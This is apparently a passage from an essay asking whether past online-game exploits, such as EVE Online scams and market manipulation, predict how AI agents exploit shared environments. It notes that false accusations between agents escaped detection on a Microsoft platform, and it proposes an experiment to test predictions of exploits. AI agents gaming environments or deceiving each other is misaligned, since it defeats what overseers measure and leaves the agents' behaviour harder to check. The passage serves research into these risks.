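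The attacks on Microsoft's platform support this objection. A false accusation creates no gold and has no win rate, so neither an accounting check nor a payoff matrix would detect it. A developer who relied too much on the history of game exploits might check carefully for copied money but never look at the messages agents send each other. Game companies also own the server, define every item and decide what counts as cheating, while agents on the internet may belong to many companies with no common authority.

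EVE Online is much less rigid than poker. Its players talk freely, form alliances, lie and run scams, and the Goonswarm group planned its market manipulation outside the game. Many environments for learning agents also have a central server, a currency and a complete log, because researchers built them that way or took them from games. In those environments, the best-supported lessons depend on the rules and hardly at all on players' psychology.

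The objection is much stronger for lessons that depend on how people behave, such as how much the threat of a ban deters cheating or how long players take to find a counter. Researchers should treat these as guesses to test on their own agents.

Researchers could also measure how useful the record of game exploits is. Before a new environment opens, one group of testers could study past game exploits while another spends the same time examining the environment's code. Each group would then list the exploits it expects, and the researchers would compare both lists with what the agents do. If the first group predicted no more of the agents' exploits than the second, its time would have been better spent on the code.
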